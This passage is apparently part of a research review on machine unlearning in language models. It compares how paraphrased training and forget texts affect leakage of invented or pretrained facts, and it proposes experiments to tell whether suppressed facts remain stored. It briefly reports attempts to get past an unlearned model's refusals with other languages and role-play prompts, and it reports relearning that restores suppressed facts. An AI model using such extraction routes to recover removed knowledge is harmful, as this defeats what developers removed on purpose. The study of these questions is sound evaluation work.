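| Three new wordings | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that learning from several descriptions makes unlearning more effective. By their count, it did at least as well as learning from one in 44 of 48 comparisons, which include a version of TOFU. But half of these comparisons use a second measure that favors models with a higher starting score. It leaves the scores undivided and extends each curve in a straight line to the point where both scores are 1. If both scores start at $s$ and the first measure gives an area of $N$, the second gives

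$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + s^2\left(N - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $N = 0.62$, a model that starts at 0.47 scores 0.53 and one that starts at 0.68 scores 0.56, even though both forget equally selectively. One pair of Llama2-7B models shows this pattern, with both scoring 0.62 on the first measure but 0.53 and 0.57 on the second.

The rows of the table also make different comparisons, because when unlearning reuses the training texts, a model that learned from three descriptions also unlearns with three. When both models unlearn with the same new texts, the advantage of learning from several descriptions shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.03. It was somewhat larger on TOFU, at 0.04 to 0.06.

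The number of wordings used in unlearning seems to matter more, at least for task vectors. They scored 0.68 when unlearning used three wordings and between 0.60 and 0.62 when it used one, regardless of how the model had learned the facts. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because the overfitted copy was trained for 20 passes through a forget set three times as large.

The GA runs are a cleaner comparison because they all went up to 75 steps with eight texts per step, enough for six passes through 100 sentences or two passes through 300. For models that had learned from one description, the area rose from 0.55 with the training text to 0.60 with one new wording and 0.62 with three. Broader texts therefore helped without more training, but most of the gain came from using even one new wording.

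### Why the learned wording could matter

A model trained only on "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" can reduce its loss by linking "Richard" to that exact sequence of words. With three paraphrases, a link between Reid and Richard that doesn't depend on the wording reduces the loss on all of them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on paraphrases led models to internalize facts more robustly.

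If a model recalls a fact through the same link for every wording, the gradients for different wordings overlap more, and unlearning one wording also weakens the others. A model trained on a single description may instead recall the fact under other wordings through looser associations, which an unlearning update on the training sentence could miss.

If this account is right, learning from several descriptions should help most when unlearning uses only one wording. The GA results weakly support this, with a gain of 0.03 for one new wording and 0.01 for three, but the task-vector results don't. Nobody measured how much the gradients overlap in these models, so the account remains a plausible guess.

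A better ratio doesn't necessarily mean less leakage. If unlearning removes 60 percent of the score on unseen wordings, a model that started at 0.68 ends at 0.27, while one that started at 0.47 ends at 0.19. Learning from several descriptions could therefore make forgetting more selective while leaving more information to extract.

### Facts woven into paragraphs

Real texts rarely state one fact per sentence. Wu and colleagues also taught models the facts in paragraphs, each combining all the facts about one person. One paragraph says that Richard Perry "is the father of Reid, Reed, Raymond, and Quentin Perry". A developer who wants to remove only the fact that Richard is Reid's father would have to weaken one part of this statement and preserve the other three.

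The models scored 0.40 to 0.46 on unseen wordings of these facts, about the same as after one separate description. But unlearning was much less selective. With GA and three new wordings, the area was between 0.45 and 0.49 on all three models, so they lost the retained facts slightly faster than the targets.

The difficulty must come from how the model learned the facts, because each unlearning sentence stated only its target and no retained facts. If the paragraph led the model to represent Richard's four sons together, lowering the probability of one relationship would also lower that of the others.

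To test this, the researchers kept the same facts in each paragraph but put each fact in its own sentence. The area rose by 0.09 to 0.14, reaching values between 0.57 and 0.69. Since the facts and their grouping were unchanged, combining facts within sentences seems to cause much of the difficulty. However, separate sentences also resemble the sentences used for unlearning and testing more closely, which could account for part of the gain.

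In another test, the researchers removed all 102 facts about 12 people, so that each paragraph belonged entirely to either the forget set or the retain set. This raised the area by 0.02 to 0.13. Entanglement could again explain the increase, but facts about other people may be easier to protect than other facts about the same person. Running this test on models that had learned separate sentences would show whether the paragraph boundaries matter.

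Wu and colleagues suggest that developers paraphrase their training texts and separate the facts that someone may later ask them to remove. This could work for a small fine-tuning set of customer records, where the sensitive facts are fairly predictable. It's harder for text collected from the web, because developers often don't know what they'll have to remove until after training.

### Rewording the forget set

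Developers can still choose the wordings used in unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* varies them through what it calls syntactic diversification. GPT-4o reworded the questions about authors' names before unlearning, and the researchers discarded versions that changed the meaning or resembled each other too closely. For example, a question that began "What is the full name of the author" became one about someone born in Kuwait City who "would later become a known author". The answers kept their original wording.

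With the reworded questions, GA needed fewer steps to stop the model from giving the names. After 50 steps, fine-tuning on name questions about other authors no longer brought any names back, although it had when GA used the original questions. The study also used Llama-3-8B to reword the questions and got nearly the same resistance to relearning, so the method doesn't depend on a particularly strong model.

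Rewording the questions also changed which answer tokens GA suppressed, even though the answers stayed the same. The loss on the sentence template had grown larger than the loss on the name, but with the reworded questions the two were about equal.

But unfamiliar questions could speed up forgetting even if they aren't diverse. GA pushes harder on less probable tokens, so if a new question lowered the probability of a name's first token from 0.99 to 0.60, the initial push would rise from 0.01 to 0.40. Using one unfamiliar template for all the questions would separate this effect from that of diversity. This is worth trying because a single new wording produced most of the gain in selectivity in Wu and colleagues' GA results.

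Utility, scored from 0 to 1 as the average of three measures, also improved. It rose from 0.16 to 0.31 for retained authors and from 0.40 to 0.49 for real authors, but stayed at about 0.61 for general facts. The model was still badly damaged, with an average probability of only 0.06 for correct answers about retained authors.

The relearning comparison holds the number of unlearning steps equal, so longer training can't explain the greater resistance to relearning. The utility comparison is less clear because the study doesn't report how many steps each model had taken before its utility was measured, and attributes the improvement partly to needing fewer steps. Rewording may therefore preserve utility mainly by letting training stop sooner, which would still help a developer but wouldn't show that each step does less damage.

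### Direct, reverse and indirect questions

Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as an asymmetric generalization problem. The facts to forget form a short list, but forgetting has to extend to every way of asking about them. The facts to retain include everything else the model knows, so no training set can list them all. A developer therefore has to show the model that forgetting should cover any phrasing of the listed facts but should not spread to other facts.

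Their SUITE benchmark covers the first part with three types of questions. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Indirect questions, as before, ask for the fact without naming the topic.

For each of the 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, the narrower training set contained a direct question and 15 variants (ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions). The broader set added reverse questions and retained questions that resembled the forgotten ones in form, vocabulary or subject. Neither set contained indirect questions. The table shows the share of facts that Llama-3.2-3B revealed in at least one answer and its average accuracy on retained questions.

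| Method | Training set | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 92% | 92% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | Narrow | 0% | 12% | 8% | 23.8% |
| Gradient difference | Broad | 4% | 4% | 0% | 45.2% |
| NPO | Narrow | 16% | 28% | 92% | 40.8% |
| NPO | Broad | 8% | 12% | 0% | 39.8% |
| RMU | Narrow | 4% | 80% | 100% | 46.9% |
| RMU | Broad | 8% | 68% | 96% | 49.8% |
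| JensUn++ | Narrow | 0% | 0% | 4% | 47.1% |
| JensUn++ | Broad | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |

With the narrow set, NPO suppressed most answers to direct questions but almost none to reverse ones, despite 15 variants of each direct question. Unlearning with paraphrases of a question doesn't seem to be enough to suppress answers to questions that ask for a different part of the fact. However, the answers to some reverse questions may be easy to guess. Only two space shuttles ever broke apart, so a model could name Challenger without knowing that it did so 73 seconds into its flight.

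The broad set eliminated NPO's leaks on reverse questions, as expected, since NPO now trained on such questions. The indirect questions are a better test because they were still new to the model. With the narrow set, they revealed three more facts than the direct questions alone for both NPO and gradient difference. With the broad set, they revealed one more for NPO and none for gradient difference. This reduction is encouraging, but it involves very few facts.

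More training can't easily explain the improvement for gradient difference. The two training sets contained similar numbers of forget examples, and the selected learning rate was ten times lower with the broad set. Even so, fewer facts leaked in total and accuracy on retained questions almost doubled. But the broad set also changed the retained questions, and the loss weights differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of varying the wording of the forgotten facts.

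After RMU training on the broad set, the model still revealed every fact through at least one type of question. As with the narrow set, RMU seems to have suppressed facts mainly when a question named the topic. More varied texts help only if the unlearning method can use what they have in common.

### Refusing in the middle of an answer

JensUn++ replaces JensUn's "No idea" reply with a more natural refusal, based on the original model's responses about things that don't exist. For Llama, the new reply is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

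It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to answer. Half of the time, the refusal directly follows the question. Otherwise, part of the correct answer comes first, and shorter parts are more likely. If the answer were "Richard Perry", the model might be trained to refuse after "Richard". Another loss term raises the probability of the refusal's first word at each position in the partial answer.

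Two more changes protect retained knowledge. JensUn++ pairs each forgotten question with a retained one in the same format, so that the format alone can't tell the model when to refuse. It also rescales the forget loss by

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the retain and forget losses with respect to the model's token scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This keeps either loss from dominating when its gradients are much larger. At the usual learning rate, JensUn++ didn't forget the facts without this step.

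The selected model revealed none of the Challenger facts for any type of question. After unlearning, its MMLU score fell from 58.0 to 57.6 percent and its accuracy on retained questions fell from 51.1 to 50.5 percent. A separate model that unlearned all four SUITE topics in sequence scored 57.8 percent on MMLU and still revealed 3 percent of the facts. Questions in French or Spanish, role-playing prompts and other attempts to get around the refusal revealed no more.

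When training included no partial answers, the training loss fell below 0.000001, yet the model still revealed 48 percent of the facts. More steps on the same examples would have had almost no error left to correct, because the model had already learned to refuse almost perfectly on them. Adding partial answers at the same learning rate brought the leakage to zero. In this case, the training contexts mattered much more than the amount of training.

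### Shared storage or more closed routes

Unlearning with more varied texts could reduce leakage by changing the representation that different wordings share, or by teaching the model to suppress the answer in more situations. Either would make the model refuse or answer wrongly when the question is reworded, so a drop in leakage alone doesn't show which one happened.

Relearning gives some evidence that JensUn++ suppresses facts rather than erasing them. Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on retained questions, and the share of Challenger facts it revealed rose from 0 to 16 percent. When the same refusal lacked its opening "Unfortunately," the share rose from 8 to 48 percent. The extra word probably made the refusal harder to undo, and is unlikely to have erased many more facts from the weights.

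The refusals to indirect questions also require some remaining knowledge. To refuse a question about the disaster of January 1986 while answering questions about other disasters, a model has to recognize which event is meant. The link between the date and the Challenger must have survived in some form, although the model may have lost details such as the 73 seconds. Peleg and colleagues treat a higher loss on the correct answers as a sign that knowledge is gone, but a model that reliably refuses would also have a higher loss on those answers.

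There is better evidence that syntactic diversification changed what the wordings share. It uses GA, so the model doesn't learn a standard refusal that later training could undo. The model also didn't reveal the names when the researchers supplied the beginning of the old answer. Its resistance to relearning probably isn't due to general damage, because the model unlearned with the original questions was more damaged and still recovered the names.

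However, the relearning test may have been too easy. Its name questions closely resembled the original forget questions (average similarity 0.45) but not the reworded ones (0.22). *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that facts return when the relearning texts match the form of the unlearning texts. If so, the researchers should also have retrained this model on reworded questions about other authors. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the model has lost the names or still stores them and could recover them through such retraining.

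Wu and colleagues measured only the probability of answers, so their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their results do suggest why both could occur. When all wordings of a fact depend on a link specific to that fact, unlearning with more varied texts might weaken that link. When the model has learned the fact together with others that it must retain, weakening the link does too much damage, and suppressing individual routes to the fact does less.

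### From planted facts to pretraining

Researchers can run these experiments with invented facts because they know every sentence in which the model learned them. They don't have this control over facts learned in pretraining. A well-known fact may appear in thousands of wordings, which should lead the model to form one link shared by all of them. It may also appear in paragraphs full of related facts, which should make that link harder to remove without affecting those facts. Based on Wu and colleagues' results, these two features should have opposite effects, but the results don't show which would be stronger.

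Their models also learned the facts in a few passes of fine-tuning, and recovery rates after relearning can differ greatly between planted facts and those learned in pretraining. The researchers taught the family facts with the same next-word objective used in pretraining, and they included several model families. Both choices make it more plausible that the results carry over to pretrained facts, but the researchers leave that test to later work.

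The SUITE results are more relevant to deployed models because the Challenger facts come from pretraining. They show that a broader mix of training questions can reduce leakage even when nobody knows the original texts, but they can't show how the wording of those texts affected unlearning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also tested whether its findings about sentence form apply to pretrained knowledge. Llama-2-7B was trained with GA to unlearn answers about Harry Potter, then trained on similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds, such as one asking for Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers to the Harry Potter questions became about as good as before unlearning, and sometimes better. Training on passages about Harry had little effect, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

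This suggests that the form of the texts matters for pretrained facts too. But Llama-2-7B is a base model that wasn't trained as a chat assistant, so the new questions may also have taught it how to answer trivia. Scores rose above the original level, which makes this likely. The study didn't repeat the Harry Potter test with a reworded forget set, so its evidence that rewording prevents recovery still comes from planted facts.

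## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most studies so far vary one thing at a time, each with its own models and facts. Their results are hard to combine because a plateau in one study and a strong internal trace in another may come from different kinds of models or questions. A better design would run five tests on the same unlearned models: a check of the scoring, a measurement of leakage at different unlearning strengths, a comparison of keywords and syntax, a comparison of narrow and broad unlearning texts, and a search for stored traces.

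### Facts and reference models

The facts should be invented and harmless, so researchers can publish everything. For example, they could invent 1,000 people, each with a father and a birthplace. The model would have to forget the fathers of 800 of these people and keep everything else. The fathers' first names should come at random from a long list, and researchers should score only the first name, since a surname like Perry is easy to guess.

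Each person also needs a description that can replace their name in a question. Reid Perry, for example, might also be "the keeper of Gull Point lighthouse". The original model should learn each fact with both the name and the description, in several sentence patterns, so that it answers all the test questions about equally well before unlearning.

The design uses three reference models built from the same pretrained model:

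- The original model learns all the invented facts.
- The retrained model goes through the same training without the 800 fathers.
- The never-taught model learns none of the invented facts.

If the retrained model guesses better than the never-taught one, the retained facts or their format must help with guessing.

### Checking the scoring

All three reference models should get the same questions, number of samples, sampling settings and scoring as the unlearned model. The retrained model's score sets the floor. Suppose an unlearned model's greedy answers are right 5 percent of the time on the trained wording and 45 percent on an unseen one, while the average probability it gives the right answer is 30 percent on the trained wording and 34 percent on the unseen one. If the retrained model gives the right answer a probability of 3 percent on both, most of the gap comes from greedy decoding,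 as the weak-test explanation predicts, and the unlearned model has kept a lot under both wordings. If the gap were as large in probabilities as in greedy answers, weak tests couldn't explain it.

Researchers should also check that a score distinguishes models that have learned the facts from models that have not. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* compared 20 measures on the 60 models, some with the facts and some without, that it used to check its depth score. Guessing would correctly rank a random pair, one model of each kind, half of the time. A probability score based on paraphrases did so only 71 percent of the time, and the ROUGE word-overlap score 72 percent. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and altered answers, reached 95 percent.

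Two scores can also agree closely on rankings but give different levels. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, exact name matching and a judge model had a correlation above 0.99, yet after 35 relearning steps, recovery was 70 percent by name matching and 100 percent by the judge. Using one score for the unlearned model and another for the floor could therefore make it look as if facts leaked when they hadn't.

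### A strength curve

To test whether unlearning stopped too soon, researchers would run each method with several learning rates, save the model at many points, and plot leakage on unseen wordings against the number of unlearning steps. They would compare only models with equal utility, measured partly by the quality of their free-form answers.

Published studies usually set a limit on utility loss instead. Deeb and Roger used a 5 percent limit on lost retain accuracy and also tried limits of 10, 30 and 100 percent. The activation-patching study tested the stability of its measures only on models that kept at least 80 percent of the original's utility. Under a limit like that, one run may lose no utility and another nearly 20 percent, so a difference in leakage could reflect a difference in damage.

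This curve should fall to the floor if the cause is under-optimization, and level off above it if the cause is intact storage. If keywords trigger the suppression, leakage should fall for wordings that contain those keywords and stay flat for the rest.

Suppose leakage at equal utility is 40 percent after 200 steps, 28 percent after 400, and 27 percent after both 800 and 1,600. Training past 400 steps barely reduces leakage, so the remaining leakage isn't due to too few steps. A different objective might still reduce it, because NPO's updates may have become very small, or GA's may no longer affect the unseen wordings.

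To help tell these cases apart, researchers could record the size of the update at each checkpoint and the angle between the gradients for the trained and unseen wordings. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports a similar measurement. In its unlearned models, the gradients for forgotten questions about authors' names were much closer to the gradients for name questions about other authors than to the gradients for other questions about the same authors.

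Researchers could then continue training from the plateau with another objective, such as the one Kim and colleagues apply where the answer forms. If leakage fell without further loss of utility, the first objective was the problem. If none of the objectives they tried worked, intact storage would become more plausible, though another objective might still work.

Plotting only the gap between two tests can be misleading. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) compared direct tests of forgotten facts with tests that also cover related facts from which a model could infer them. The gap in measured forgetting grew with more epochs, while utility stayed mostly intact. The facts may have become easier to infer, or direct forgetting may simply have improved while inference stayed the same. Enlarging the forget set from 50 to 100 narrowed the gap but damaged utility. Researchers should therefore plot both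 scores, and also plot them for the retrained model, since it can make some of the same inferences.

### Changing keywords and syntax separately

A test of the keyword-suppression explanation needs to vary a question's keywords and syntax separately. Suppose the model unlearned "Who is Reid Perry's father?", and Perry is the Gull Point lighthouse keeper. "Reid Perry's father is which man?" could be the version that changes only the syntax, and "Who is the Gull Point lighthouse keeper's dad?" the version that changes only the keywords. "The Gull Point lighthouse keeper's dad is which man?" changes both.

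The table shows an invented result, as accuracy after unlearning.

| | Same keywords | New keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Same syntax | 5% | 70% |
| New syntax | 10% | 75% |

New keywords raise accuracy by 65 points with either syntax, from 5 to 70 percent with the old syntax and from 10 to 75 percent with the new. New syntax adds 5 points with either set of keywords, so the suppression in this example depends almost entirely on the keywords.

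If the pattern were reversed, new syntax alone would give 70 percent and new keywords alone 10 percent, with the other two results unchanged. Syntax would then account for 65 points and keywords for 5.

Averages can also hide how keywords and syntax interact. If the original prompt scores 5 percent, changing either the keywords or the syntax alone gives 10 percent, and changing both gives 75 percent, each change has an average effect of 35 points. Either the old keywords or the old syntax is then enough to suppress the answer. If changing either alone gives 70 percent instead, the averages are still 35 points, but suppression needs both the old keywords and the old syntax. Studies should therefore report all four scores.

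Intact storage without a particular trigger predicts high scores for all three new versions. Under-optimization predicts the most leakage where a question has least in common with the trained one, usually when both have changed. If the apparent gap comes from weak tests, the four scores should be similar once all versions are scored the same way.

A large keyword effect can have causes other than the model avoiding a word. Unlearning may have damaged its representation of Reid under that name, or only the link from his name to his father. Testing the model on questions about Reid's birthplace, which it should still answer correctly, would help distinguish these possibilities. If it fails these too, the suppression covers more than facts about his father.

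Peleg and colleagues report results for similar retained questions in SUITE. After RMU training on the narrower set, accuracy on other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44 percent to zero. Accuracy on closely related topics was 36 percent before and 38 percent after. Accuracy fell much less on questions that only shared a word with the topic, so RMU seems to have suppressed the shuttle as a subject more than the word "Challenger". In the proposed test, suppressing Reid as a subject would also block answers to questions about the lighthouse keeper, while suppressing his name would not.

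Some wordings may be easier than others, so each of the four versions should serve as the trained wording for a quarter of the facts, and the original and retrained models should also answer all four. The edit distance in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* can't distinguish changes in words from changes in syntax, because replacing a long name also changes it. The paper also compares sentences by their part-of-speech sequences and parse trees (diagrams of sentence structure), which are better suited to checking that a new wording changes only what it should.

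The answer itself may also trigger suppression. Asking the four questions again with lettered options, one of them "Richard", would show whether the model can still identify the father even though it doesn't output his name.

### One wording or several

In the coverage test, some models would unlearn each fact from one wording and others from several, with the same total number of updates. For example, one group could train 12 times on one wording of a question about Reid's father, and another could train three times on each of four wordings. A third group should train 12 times on one wording that the original model has never seen, since unfamiliar text can speed up GA by itself. Researchers would then test all the models on wordings that none of them saw during unlearning.

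If only the amount of training matters, the groups should leak about equally. If training on one wording misses what the wordings share, training on several should reduce leakage on all the new wordings. If storage is intact, training on several wordings could also reduce leakage by blocking more routes to the fact, but the stored trace should stay strong. If training suppresses the fact only when certain keywords appear, variety should help only if it changes those keywords. To test this, one group could train on varied syntax with the same keywords, and another on varied keywords with the same syntax.

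Wu and colleagues ran most of this test when they compared exact, single and multiple wordings. On their extended version of TOFU, however, models gave the answers an average probability of 0.99 in the training texts but only 0.12 to 0.16 in unseen wordings, even before unlearning. A model could therefore appear to forget well under new wordings simply because it never answered them well.

Test questions can also resemble the unlearning texts in style if the same model writes both. To reduce this risk, Peleg and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro to write the test variants.

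### Looking for stored traces

To test whether the facts are still stored, researchers would copy hidden states from the unlearned model into the model that was never taught the facts, as Kim and colleagues did with a model before unlearning. They would do this for the trained wording and for several unseen ones.

If the facts are still stored intact, states from the unlearned model should work about as well as the original model's, at least in earlier layers. If optimization was incomplete, the effect should be weaker and shrink as unlearning continues. If a keyword trigger is responsible, the effect should drop in later layers. If weak tests alone explain the gap, the trace should be about as strong for wordings used in unlearning as for unseen ones.

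If copying fails, two checks would help show whether the never-taught model can read the copied states. States copied from the original model should produce the right fathers, and states copied from the unlearned model should produce the birthplaces it was meant to keep. The never-taught model doesn't know these birthplaces either, so a correct answer must come from the copied state. Even if both checks succeed, unlearning may have changed only the states for forgotten facts into a form the never-taught model can't use.

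Relearning would provide a second measure that doesn't depend on reading hidden states. Researchers would split the 800 forgotten facts into five groups, as Deeb and Roger did with theirs, then retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth, rotating until every group had been tested. They would retrain the original and never-taught models in the same way and use them as controls to correct the recovered share. If the facts are still stored intact, that share should be high even after strong unlearning. If the cause is incomplete optimization, the share should fall as unlearning gets stronger. If the cause is a keyword trigger, retraining on text that restores the trigger should recover more facts. If the cause is weak tests, facts that the tests missed should return, but lucky guesses should not.

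The never-taught model needs as many attempts as the others because each attempt is another chance to score well by luck. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded accuracy after each of six passes. On 157 questions with four options, guessing gives an average of 25 percent with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the 31.2 percent that their never-taught control reached could be partly luck.

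A failure to recover facts may also mean that relearning was too weak. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material harder. When they searched more widely over settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### Reading the results together

The table lists the main joint outcomes, with the scoring matched and the floor subtracted. "Broader texts" means using several wordings while keeping the number of updates the same.

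| Strength curve at equal utility | Keywords and syntax | Broader texts | Stored traces | Explanation favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off above the floor with every objective | All new versions leak | Help mainly with similar wordings | Close to the original's at every strength | Intact storage |
| Falls to the floor | Most leakage when both change | No better than one wording | Shrink with leakage | Under-optimization: too few steps |
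| Levels off, then falls with another objective | Most leakage when both change | Reduce leakage | Shrink after the objective changes | Under-optimization: poor objective |
| Same for trained and unseen wordings | All four scores similar | Make no difference | Equally strong for all wordings | Weak tests, if cruder scoring showed a gap |
| Falls only where the trigger is present | One change has most of the effect | Help only if they vary the trigger | Strong early, with a late drop | Keyword suppression and intact storage |
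| Falls to the floor | All four scores low | Reduce leakage | Stay strong | Intact storage with the tested routes closed |
| Falls partway | One change matters more | Help somewhat | Weaker, but above the floor | Under-optimization and keyword suppression |
| No fall before utility collapses | Any pattern | Little help | Shrink only as utility falls | Undecided: the fact may share weights with retained knowledge |

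The storage result distinguishes some of these cases. For example, leakage falls to the floor in two rows, but the model still stores the facts in only one of them. Researchers should plot the storage result for each fact because an average can hide differences between facts.

No published study appears to combine all five tests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* comes close. It varies the number of steps, compares texts about the same people with texts of the same form, rewords the unlearning questions, and uses a retrained model as a control. But it separates people from form in the relearning texts rather than in the test questions, and it doesn't copy hidden states. The activation-patching study includes the reference models and a wide range of unlearning strengths but patches activations only on the trained questions. Deeb and Roger combine relearning with a strength curve but don't vary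 keywords and syntax separately.

### How many facts

Small studies can find a 65-point effect but not a 5-point one. If each of the four scores in the keyword-and-syntax test comes from $n$ different facts, the 95 percent margin of error for an average effect is about

$$1.96 \times \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

where the $p_i$ are the four accuracies. In the invented example, 100 facts per score give a margin of about 7 points. The keyword effect would be clear, but the 5-point syntax effect could easily be zero. With 800 facts, the margin is about 2.5 points. Testing the same facts in all four versions usually makes it smaller still.

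Adding paraphrases is no substitute for adding facts, because answers about the same fact tend to succeed or fail together. Even with 15 variants of each question, SUITE covers only 25 facts per topic. The template-injection test used ten names, so a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 26 percent. Deeb and Roger tested 314 questions over two runs, which gives a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

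Results also vary between unlearning runs. The p-values from Kim and colleagues' three NPO runs had a standard deviation of more than two thirds of their mean. Repeating the whole design with several random seeds would show whether a result comes from the method or from chance variation in one run.

### Facts learned in pretraining

Planted facts differ from pretrained ones in how closely they connect to other knowledge. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied such connections using facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models recalled more closely connected facts more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After unlearning with a method that replaces the original answers with more generic ones, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After GA with a penalty for departing from the original predictions,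 it was negative (−0.14 to −0.25).

Testing on isolated planted facts might therefore overstate how much GA leaks for well-connected facts and understate how much the other method does. The effect seems modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Researchers could allow for it by planting facts with different numbers of connections and comparing them with pretrained facts that the original model answers equally well.

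Training a small model from scratch would give more control. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses artificial facts in which subjects, relationships, answers and grammar each have their own tokens. Its 31-million-parameter model learned six facts about each of 120,000 subjects with at least 95 percent accuracy. Training takes about 24 hours on one graphics card, so building all three reference models with five random seeds each would take about 15 days on that card.

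Subjects and sentence patterns use separate tokens, so researchers can change one without changing the other, which suits the keyword-and-syntax test. Each answer has 400 possible values, so random guesses succeed 0.25 percent of the time. But the model trains on each artificial sentence hundreds of times and never learns ordinary language, so its results could show that an explanation is possible but not how often it applies to a large model. Researchers would still need to repeat the main tests on pretrained facts in a larger model.

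### Without a retrained model

For facts from pretraining, there is usually no model retrained without them to serve as a baseline. One substitute is to ask the same kinds of questions about invented people or events, which the model can answer only by guessing. Another is to use a model trained before the event in question took place. Neither is an exact match, because real facts may be easier to infer than invented ones, and an older model may differ in other ways. These differences matter less for facts with unpredictable answers, such as exact dates.

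The activation-patching study also tested a version of its depth score that needs no retrained model. This version keeps only the second stage and averages the fall in the answer's log-probability over all layers and facts. It ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994 and 96.7 percent of the models within ten places of their original rank.

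That is good enough to choose between methods or settings, but a developer can't use it to judge how close any of them comes to complete removal. Because all 150 models share the same original and the same forget set, the rankings may also be less reliable for other models or facts. The strength curve, the keyword-and-syntax test and the coverage test can still show which changes reduce leakage. Without a floor, though, a curve that levels off at 10 percent could reflect either a remaining trace or ordinary guessing.
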